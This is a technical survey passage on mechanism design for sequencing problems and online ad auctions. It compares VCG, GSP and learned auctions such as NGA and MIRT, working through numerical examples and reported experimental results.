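As in the second-price auction, agents 1 and 2 would each do just as well by reporting truthfully, so this equilibrium relies on them choosing reports that are never better than the truth and sometimes worse.

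### Costs that are not proportional to time

*Achieving the first best in sequencing problems* (Mitra, 2002) shows that in a broader class of sequencing problems, budget balance is possible only if costs are linear in time. With nonlinear costs, the best order of two jobs can depend on what comes before them. Suppose each agent's cost is w times the square of its finishing time. One job takes an hour and has w = 10, and another takes two hours and has w = 18. If they start at once, the longer job should go first, at a combined cost of 162 instead of 172. If they start after a very urgent three-hour job, the shorter one should go first, and the combined cost of the two is 808 instead of 810. Removing the urgent job therefore reorders the others. VCG payments still make truthful bidding dominant, but they no longer split into terms that each depend on only two agents.

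Jobs of equal length are easier to handle because the agent with the higher w goes first whatever the shape of the costs. Mitra found in 2001 that balance is then possible for a fairly large class of curved costs. With squared costs, for example, the harm one agent does to another depends on how many others are ahead, so each term involves up to three agents and the planner needs a fourth to receive it.

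### Private job lengths

Kittsteiner and Moldovanu describe a colleague who gets to go first because the job is only a few pages long, then discovers that another chapter is needed. In the example, agent 2 could claim its job takes 0.9 hours. Its w / t would be 6.67, so it would go first and pay 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, instead of bearing a total cost of 10. Agent 1 would wait two hours.

The VCG proof fails here, as it does for private continuation probabilities, because the others' waiting costs depend on agent 2's true job length, while the planner calculates them from the length agent 2 reports. If the planner can time the jobs, it can charge for actual hours. Agent 2 would then pay 16 for first place and would not want it. Truthful reporting becomes an ex post equilibrium, though not a dominant strategy.

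*Simple Sequencing Problems with Interdependent Costs* (Hain and Mitra, 2003) studies a planner that cannot easily observe or verify job lengths, which are the only private information. All agents have the same known cost F(x) of finishing at time x, so the shortest job should go first. For each job ahead of it, an agent receives what the owner of a job of that same length would lose by going directly behind that job instead of taking its place. The planner can also charge each agent an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

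Truthful reporting can be an ex post equilibrium if and only if F is concave, meaning that each extra hour costs no more than the one before. Suppose there are two agents and F(x) = 12x − x² for times up to 6. If the first agent's job takes two hours, the second agent receives F(4) − F(2) = 12.

| Length of agent's job | Loss from going second | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F(3) − F(1) = 16 | First place |
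| 2 | F(4) − F(2) = 12 | Either |
| 3 | F(5) − F(3) = 8 | Second place and 12 |

If an agent who finishes at time x loses F(x) = x², the agents with long jobs should go last, but they also lose the most by waiting, because each hour of delay hurts more the later an agent finishes. Waiting behind a two-hour job adds 16 to the loss of an agent with a three-hour job and only 8 to that of an agent with a one-hour job. Any compensation that persuaded the agent with the three-hour job to wait would also tempt the agent with the one-hour job to claim a long one, so no payments can make truthful reporting dominant with this order.

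When waiting costs are concave, truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy. Suppose the rival claims two hours but its job takes three. An agent with a 2.2-hour job would lose 13.8 by waiting and receive only 12, so it does better by claiming less than two hours. With linear costs, the compensation exactly covers the wait, so agents have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth.

Hain and Mitra also show that, among cost functions F that a power series can represent, these payments can add up to zero exactly when F is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2. Linear costs therefore need at least three agents and quadratic costs at least four, and balance is impossible with two.

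### Private lengths and private waiting costs

If waiting cost per hour (w) and job length are both private, no payments based on reports make truthful reporting even an ex post equilibrium for the order with the lowest total waiting cost, as De and Mitra point out. The reason is the same as for private continuation probabilities. Suppose agent 1 has a one-hour job and w = 6. A second agent with w = 6 should go first if its job takes half an hour and second if it takes two hours. Going first saves it 6 in waiting costs either way, so first place must cost it exactly 6 more than second. If its w is 3, the same reasoning requires a difference of exactly 3, but the price difference cannot be both 6 and 3.

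De and Mitra show that the planner can still sort the agents by hourly waiting cost w alone. For every job behind it, each agent pays that job's length times its owner's w. Moving ahead of a job saves an agent that job's length in waiting time and costs it the owner's w per hour saved, so the agent wants to move ahead of exactly the jobs whose owners have a lower w than its own. An agent's reported length affects neither its place nor its payment. Truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium, and with three or more agents the payments can also balance.

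This order minimises the highest cost any agent bears, counting the time its own job takes, but its total cost can be high. A ten-hour job with w = 7 goes ahead of a one-hour job with w = 6. The two agents' costs are 70 and 66, for a total of 136, while the reverse order would give 77 and 6, for a total of 83.

A planner might instead want only to minimize what it pays the agents on average. *On optimal mechanism design for a sequencing problem* (2015) concludes that there is generally no hope of a formula for the best scheme when both numbers are private. *Optimal Mechanism Design for a Sequencing Problem with Two-Dimensional Types* shows that linear programming can still find the best scheme in polynomial time if truthful reporting only has to be best for each agent on average, given its beliefs about the others.

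## How do the auctions in use compare?

Most large ad auctions have treated click rates as separable. How much this costs depends on how strongly real ads affect each other's clicks.

### How large are the effects?

The cascade model is well regarded largely because of an experiment in which Craswell and Taylor altered the ranking of a major search engine's results and recorded how clicks changed. The model fitted the data best, but only for the early ranks. Two simpler explanations fitted badly: that attention fades steadily with rank, and that some users click on the top result whatever it is. The experiment used ordinary search results instead of ads, and Farina and Gatti point out that its version of the cascade assumes users stop only when they click.

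Jeziorski and Segal (2015), in *What Makes Them Click*, used records of individual users of Microsoft Live, the search engine that preceded Bing, and found that an ad's click rate depends on which other ads appear with it. They then fitted a model of how users choose what to click and simulated changes to the page. In the simulations, users would click on ads 51 percent more often if ads faced no competition, and placing ads in the best positions would raise welfare by 27 percent.

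A loss of a third of clicks is about what an ad suffers by moving from the first slot to the second, since Farina and Gatti estimated the second slot's position factor at 0.71 from Yahoo data. It is also far more than the 6 percent an ad loses in the first-click cascade when the three ads above it have click rates of 2 percent. The result counts against the argument that real pages are almost separable because few users click on any one ad.

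The estimates depend heavily on the fitted model, though. In the working-paper version of *What Makes them Click*, Jeziorski and Segal (2010) estimated that better matching would gain 13.3 percent of users' welfare and that telling users how relevant each ad was would add 14 percent. The published version's estimate for a similar change is 1.6 percent. The 2010 version also has the only estimate of the loss from using the wrong click model. A search engine that tried to optimize how it matched ads to positions while ignoring externalities could lose up to 16 percent of total welfare.

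The same records contradict the cascade model's order of clicks. Fershtman and Pavan report that about half of the searchers in Jeziorski and Segal's data did not click on ads in the order they appeared on the page. Of the searchers who clicked more than once, over half clicked on a higher ad after a lower one. Ads also affected the click rates of the ads above them.

Fershtman and Pavan's model explains how a lower ad can do this. The following example is an original calculation with their model. A user wants to buy one product from a page with two ads, and each ad she reads and each link she clicks delays the purchase, lowering its value to her by 10 percent. A weak ad leads to a product worth between 0 and 1 to her and a strong ad to one worth between 0 and 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The top ad is weak, and she thinks the next is equally likely to be weak or strong.

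1. Each possible step has a threshold, and the user takes the step with the highest one unless she has already found a product worth more. Clicking on the weak ad has a threshold of 0.63, and reading the next ad has one of 0.88, so she reads on before clicking.
2. If the second ad is strong, clicking on it has a threshold of 1.25, so she clicks on it first. She returns to the top ad only if the product she finds is worth less than 0.63, which happens 31 percent of the time.
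3. If the second ad is weak too, the two are equally attractive. If she then starts at the top, she always clicks on the top ad.

The ad in the lower slot thus reduces the top ad's click rate from 100 to 31 percent. VCG payments can account for this if the auctioneer knows the click rates for each page. But in the model, clicks in different positions also lead to purchases at different rates, so an advertiser's value per click depends on the ad's position. An auctioneer that could also estimate purchase rates might ask advertisers for their value per sale instead.

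All these data come from search pages of more than fifteen years ago. Liu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested ads inside AI assistants' answers, but they used made-up click rates, so their tests give no evidence of how large the effect is there.

### Why truthful bidding fails under GSP

GSP ranks ads by bid times standalone click rate, and each advertiser pays the lowest price that keeps its rank. That price depends on the next bid, not on the harm the ad does to others.

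In the running example, where D's value per click is 4.5, truthful bids put D on top, and every reader clicks on D and leaves. D's advertiser pays 2, the value of a look at A, and keeps 2.5. The truthful bids happen to form an equilibrium here. Welfare is 4.5, or 98 percent of the maximum, and the auctioneer earns 2, compared with 2.48 under VCG payments.

Suppose a click on A is worth 5.5 to its advertiser instead of 4, so that a look at A is worth 2.75. If D's advertiser bids truthfully, it pays 2.75 and keeps 1.75. If it bids 2 instead, D drops below A but still gets half the readers at a price of 0.5 per click, and its advertiser keeps 0.5 × 4 = 2.

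GSP still does fairly well when click rates are separable. If no advertiser would prefer its neighbour's slot at its neighbour's price, the ads are in the best order and the auctioneer earns at least as much as under VCG. In *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions*, Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2014) report a result by Caragiannis and colleagues that the best order yields at most about 1.3 times the total value of the worst equilibrium.

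### GSP's equilibria when ads drive readers away

The guarantee does not hold when users follow the cascade model. Ioannis Giotis and Anna Karlin proved the main results in 2008, and Farina and Gatti filled in missing proofs and added revenue results. The table shows how many times larger the best possible welfare can be than the equilibrium welfare in an auction with K slots.

| | Advertisers may bid above their values | Nobody bids above its value |
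|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium | no limit | K |
| Best equilibrium, in the least favourable auction | between K/2 and K | K |

When advertisers overbid, a single ad can reduce welfare to zero. In the earlier example with separable VCG prices, an advertiser bid 4 for a worthless ad that drove every reader away, and paid nothing for the top slot. The same bids form an equilibrium with zero welfare under GSP, because the other advertiser would have to pay 4 for a slot worth 1 to it.

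Without overbidding, the loss cannot exceed a factor of K. Let m be the highest value per look of any ad.

1. The best page has K slots, so it is worth at most K × m.
2. If the ad worth m is on top, every reader sees it and the page is worth at least m.
3. If another ad is on top, its advertiser has bid no more than that ad's own value per look, w. The advertiser of the ad worth m could take the top slot at that price and gain at least m − w. In equilibrium it must already be gaining that much lower down, so the page is worth at least w + (m − w) = m.

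Farina and Gatti give an example where even the best equilibrium is this bad. In a version with three slots, the slots have equal position factors and there are three ads, each worth 1 when a reader looks at it. Ad 1 drives away every reader who sees it and the other two drive away none, so the best page shows ad 1 last and is worth 3. Ties go to ad 1.

- If ad 1 is last, the advertiser on top could bid just above ad 1, keep all its readers and pay less.
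- If ad 1 is second, the ad in slot 3 gets no readers. Its advertiser could move up to slot 2 by paying ad 1's bid, which is less than 1 if nobody overbids, because otherwise ad 1 would have won the tie for the top slot.
- That leaves ad 1 on top, with a bid of 1 while the others bid zero. The page is worth 1.

If overbidding is possible, there is also an equilibrium with ad 1 in the second slot. Ad 2's advertiser bids 2, ad 1's bids 1, ad 3's bids zero, and the page is worth 2. The page is still worth 2 with more slots and ads, which gives the ratio of K/2. Farina and Gatti instead have one advertiser bid 2 and everyone else bid 1. Those bids are not an equilibrium, because ad 1's advertiser could drop to the last slot, keep every reader and pay nothing, but the result holds with the bids given here.

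Either GSP or VCG can earn more revenue. Suppose four ads compete for three slots, ad 1 is worth 1 per look, and the other three are worth 0.99. Ad 1 again drives away all its readers, while the others drive away none. If ad 1's advertiser bids 1 and the rest bid zero, no advertiser can gain by changing its bid, and GSP earns nothing. VCG would charge three advertisers 0.99 each. In another of Farina and Gatti's examples, two ads worth 1 and 1/3 fill two slots, and the first drives nobody away. GSP earns 1/3 in equilibrium, while VCG earns nothing because neither ad makes the other worse off.

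The examples with large welfare losses all use an extreme case, an ad that drives every reader away. Thompson and Leyton-Brown looked at typical cases. They generated auctions at random, limited bids to fixed increments, and computed exact equilibria for seven models of advertisers and users, including the cascade. They compared weighted GSP with its two predecessors, an auction in which winners paid their own bids and a GSP that ranked ads by bid alone. Weighted GSP consistently had the highest welfare and the most clicks, and it almost always did well on average, even in models with bad worst cases. Revenue varied widely with the model, the distribution of values and the choice of equilibrium. The results explain why GSP may have been good enough for search engines, but the older auctions are a lower standard of comparison than VCG with correct click rates.

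Fershtman and Pavan found another source of inefficiency in the version of GSP that Edelman and colleagues had analysed, in which a price rises and advertisers drop out one by one. This version reaches the best ranking of advertisers when click rates are separable, but it may not when users click in any order.

### What platforms run

Thompson and Leyton-Brown report that Overture, and later Yahoo, charged winning search advertisers their own bids from 1997 to 2002. They report that Yahoo then ranked ads by bid alone until 2007, when it joined Google and Microsoft in using weighted GSP.

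Farina and Gatti wrote in 2017 that search engines still used GSP, while Google and Facebook used VCG for contextual advertising, which places ads beside content other than search results. Both kinds of auction assumed separable click rates, so even the VCG auctions had the incentive problems that separable prices cause when users follow the cascade model. The common explanation for keeping GSP in search was the cost of switching. In favor of switching, Farina and Gatti note that VCG earned more than GSP in a 2016 experiment by McLaughlin and Friedman, and that VCG extends to ads with extra features such as maps and reviews, for which GSP works badly.

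*A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) still counted GSP and its variants among the most common auctions in industry, because they take little compute and are easy to interpret. The paper comes from Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services, where some auctions no longer use these designs. *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from Meituan, describes an auction already running on a commercial ad platform, in which a neural network chooses the whole list of ads with the goal of increasing both revenue and orders.

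### Auctions that learn to price a page

A learned auction uses neural networks, trained on past or simulated requests, for some steps that other auctions carry out by formula. The network can use the whole page as input, including the posts or search results between the ads. It therefore doesn't need a cascade or any other fixed form for the click rates, but it is difficult to keep advertisers bidding truthfully.

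Most learned auctions aim for approximate truthfulness and measure the shortfall by regret, the most an advertiser could add to its gain by misreporting while the others' bids stay fixed. This differs from the regret of an auctioneer that is learning click rates. In the earlier example of separable prices for cascade users, the advertiser gained 1.55 by bidding truthfully and 1.8 by underbidding, so its regret is 0.25, or 16 percent of its truthful gain. An auction is DSIC exactly when regret is zero for every bidder and every set of bids.

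NGA, the auction of Zheng and colleagues, has two parts.

1. A generator scores every ad and every organic item, meaning unpaid content, for every position, and produces candidate lists. The scores include the bids.
2. An evaluator predicts each item's clicks and purchases given the whole list. It also outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each ad, and the advertiser pays that fraction of its bid per click. The list with the highest predicted mix of revenue and orders wins.

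In NGA, no advertiser pays more than its bid, so truthful bidders cannot lose money. Truthfulness comes only from training, which rewards the evaluator for revenue and subtracts a penalty that grows with regret. The rule is not guaranteed to be monotone. Bids influence which lists the generator produces, so NGA has the same defect as the rule that keeps ads in order of p × v. Its evaluator also maximises something other than welfare.

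Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026), in *MIRT*, describe how this can hurt an advertiser that bids more. At a low bid, an ad for outdoor equipment might appear just below a friend's post about hiking and get many clicks. A higher bid might move the ad up the feed and away from the post. In their default simulation, a perfectly matching post directly above an ad multiplies its click rate by 1.5, while moving up one place changes the rate by only a few hundredths. An ad that moves up and away from such a post therefore loses nearly a third of its clicks.

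Zheng and colleagues trained NGA on two weeks of data from May 2025 and tested it on the following day. The whole dataset had about 225 million page requests, each with 30 candidate ads, 20 organic items in a fixed order, and ten slots. They compared NGA with a version of GSP that gives a bonus for expected orders, and with two earlier learned auctions. Deep Neural Auction (DNA) accounts for the set of candidate ads, and Contextual Generative Auction (CGA) also accounts for their order.

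| Auction | Revenue per 1,000 views (rescaled) | Click rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP with order bonus | 200.42 | 5.26% | 11.4% |
| DNA | 210.39 | 5.54% | 8.5% |
| CGA | 221.49 | 5.75% | 3.8% |
| NGA | 226.47 | 5.83% | 2.9% |

On these figures, the learned auctions are closer to truthful than GSP and earn more. NGA brings in 13 percent more revenue than GSP and 2 percent more than CGA. But the platform's model predicted the click rates and revenue, and NGA could choose ad positions while the other auctions had to use fixed ones. Zheng and colleagues also ran a live test on 2 percent of the platform's traffic, which, like the first comparison, did not include VCG. Compared with the existing learned auction, NGA raised revenue by 1.9 percent and clicks by 1.6 percent, and it responded 6.5 percent faster.

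Fang and colleagues designed their auction for joint ads, in which a store and a brand share one slot. A bid is a pair of numbers, one from the store and one from the brand. Either can be zero, so the auction can also sell ordinary ads. It guarantees individual rationality but only approximate truthfulness. They report that it earns more revenue than existing auctions without worsening users' experience, and they cite weak revenue as the problem with an earlier VCG-based auction for joint ads.

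The paper's title mentions externalities, but its formal model gives each ad the click rate of its slot. Although the auction considers ads and organic items together, a neighbour in the model reduces an advertiser's clicks only by taking a better slot. Maximising welfare exactly would be easy with these click rates, so the reason to use a neural network is revenue and user experience.

### Exact truthfulness from a learned set of pages

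Elahi and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, designed the Maximal-in-Range Transformer (MIRT), an auction that uses a neural network and keeps truthful bidding exactly dominant. They train the network to propose pages without seeing the bids.

1. The network sees the ads, the organic posts and the user's features, and generates a range of, say, 32 feeds.
2. The auctioneer then looks at the bids and chooses the feed in that range with the highest welfare. A post counts towards welfare through a known value for each time a user engages with it.
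3. Each advertiser makes the pivot payment calculated over the same range, so it also pays for harm to posts.

The VCG proof applies unchanged because the bids do not affect the range. The posts act like the fixed bonuses of an affine maximiser.

The network has to choose the feeds as a set. If all 32 were the same, bids would have no effect, and every advertiser would pay nothing because the page would be the same if it bid zero. During training, Elahi and colleagues therefore draw eight sets of bids for each request and reward the network for the welfare of the best feed in the range, averaged over those sets. Including a feed that is valuable only when one particular advertiser bids high can still raise this reward.

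MIRT was tested on simulated feeds with 24 positions, filled by 18 posts and six of ten candidate ads. There are about 10²⁶ such feeds, too many to compute exact VCG, so the share of the best possible welfare that MIRT achieves is unknown. The study compared MIRT with its own adaptations of CGA and NGA and with a range of random feeds.

| Auction | Advertisers' welfare | Total welfare, including posts | Payments | Regret |
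|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random feeds | 8.22 | 27.16 | 2.05 | 0 |
| MIRT, 32 feeds | 11.47 | 32.02 | 2.26 | 0 |
| MIRT, 256 feeds | 11.94 | 32.50 | 2.80 | 0 |
| CGA | 10.17 | 31.08 | 3.13 | 10.5% |
| NGA | 10.22 | 31.10 | 2.41 | 11.2% |

With 256 feeds, MIRT gives advertisers 17 percent more welfare than CGA and collects 10 percent less in payments. More feeds raise payments because the pivot payment depends on how well the others could do without the bidder, and a short list contains few good alternatives for them. The extra feeds add little time because the network generates them in parallel.

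The payments collected by CGA and NGA were calculated with truthful bids. An advertiser that can gain 10 percent by misreporting has a reason to do so, and the simulation doesn't show what the auctions would earn if advertisers misreported. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for regret. With a penalty one thousandth as strong, CGA collected 4.93 and NGA 4.32, and regret was between 10 and 16 percent.

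MIRT does not always lead in welfare. In larger feeds of 36 positions, the version with 32 feeds fell slightly behind both CGA and NGA, and MIRT needed 256 feeds to overtake them. Elahi and colleagues also ran a search that sees the bids and builds a good feed step by step. It has no payment rule, so it cannot serve as an auction, but it shows how much welfare is available. Its welfare was about 3 percent higher than that of MIRT with 256 feeds, both in the larger feeds and when a similar post anywhere nearby gave an ad a fixed boost.

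Elahi and colleagues rebuilt CGA and NGA for feeds in which posts can move and tested them on simulated data, trying 20 alternative bids for each advertiser. Regret was about three to four times as high as in the tests at Meituan. Pushing it lower reduced performance, though they acknowledge that other training settings might do better. They also warn that the search may miss some profitable lies. Measured regret is therefore only a lower limit on what an advertiser could gain by lying, which is a problem for every approximately truthful auction, including NGA with its measured regret of 2.9 percent.

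MIRT avoids that uncertainty about bids but not about clicks. Its simulation uses the same click rates to generate the simulated users' behaviour and to calculate welfare and payments. A real platform would need a second network to estimate how each post affects each ad, and if that network's errors differed from feed to feed, advertisers would again have a reason to misreport.
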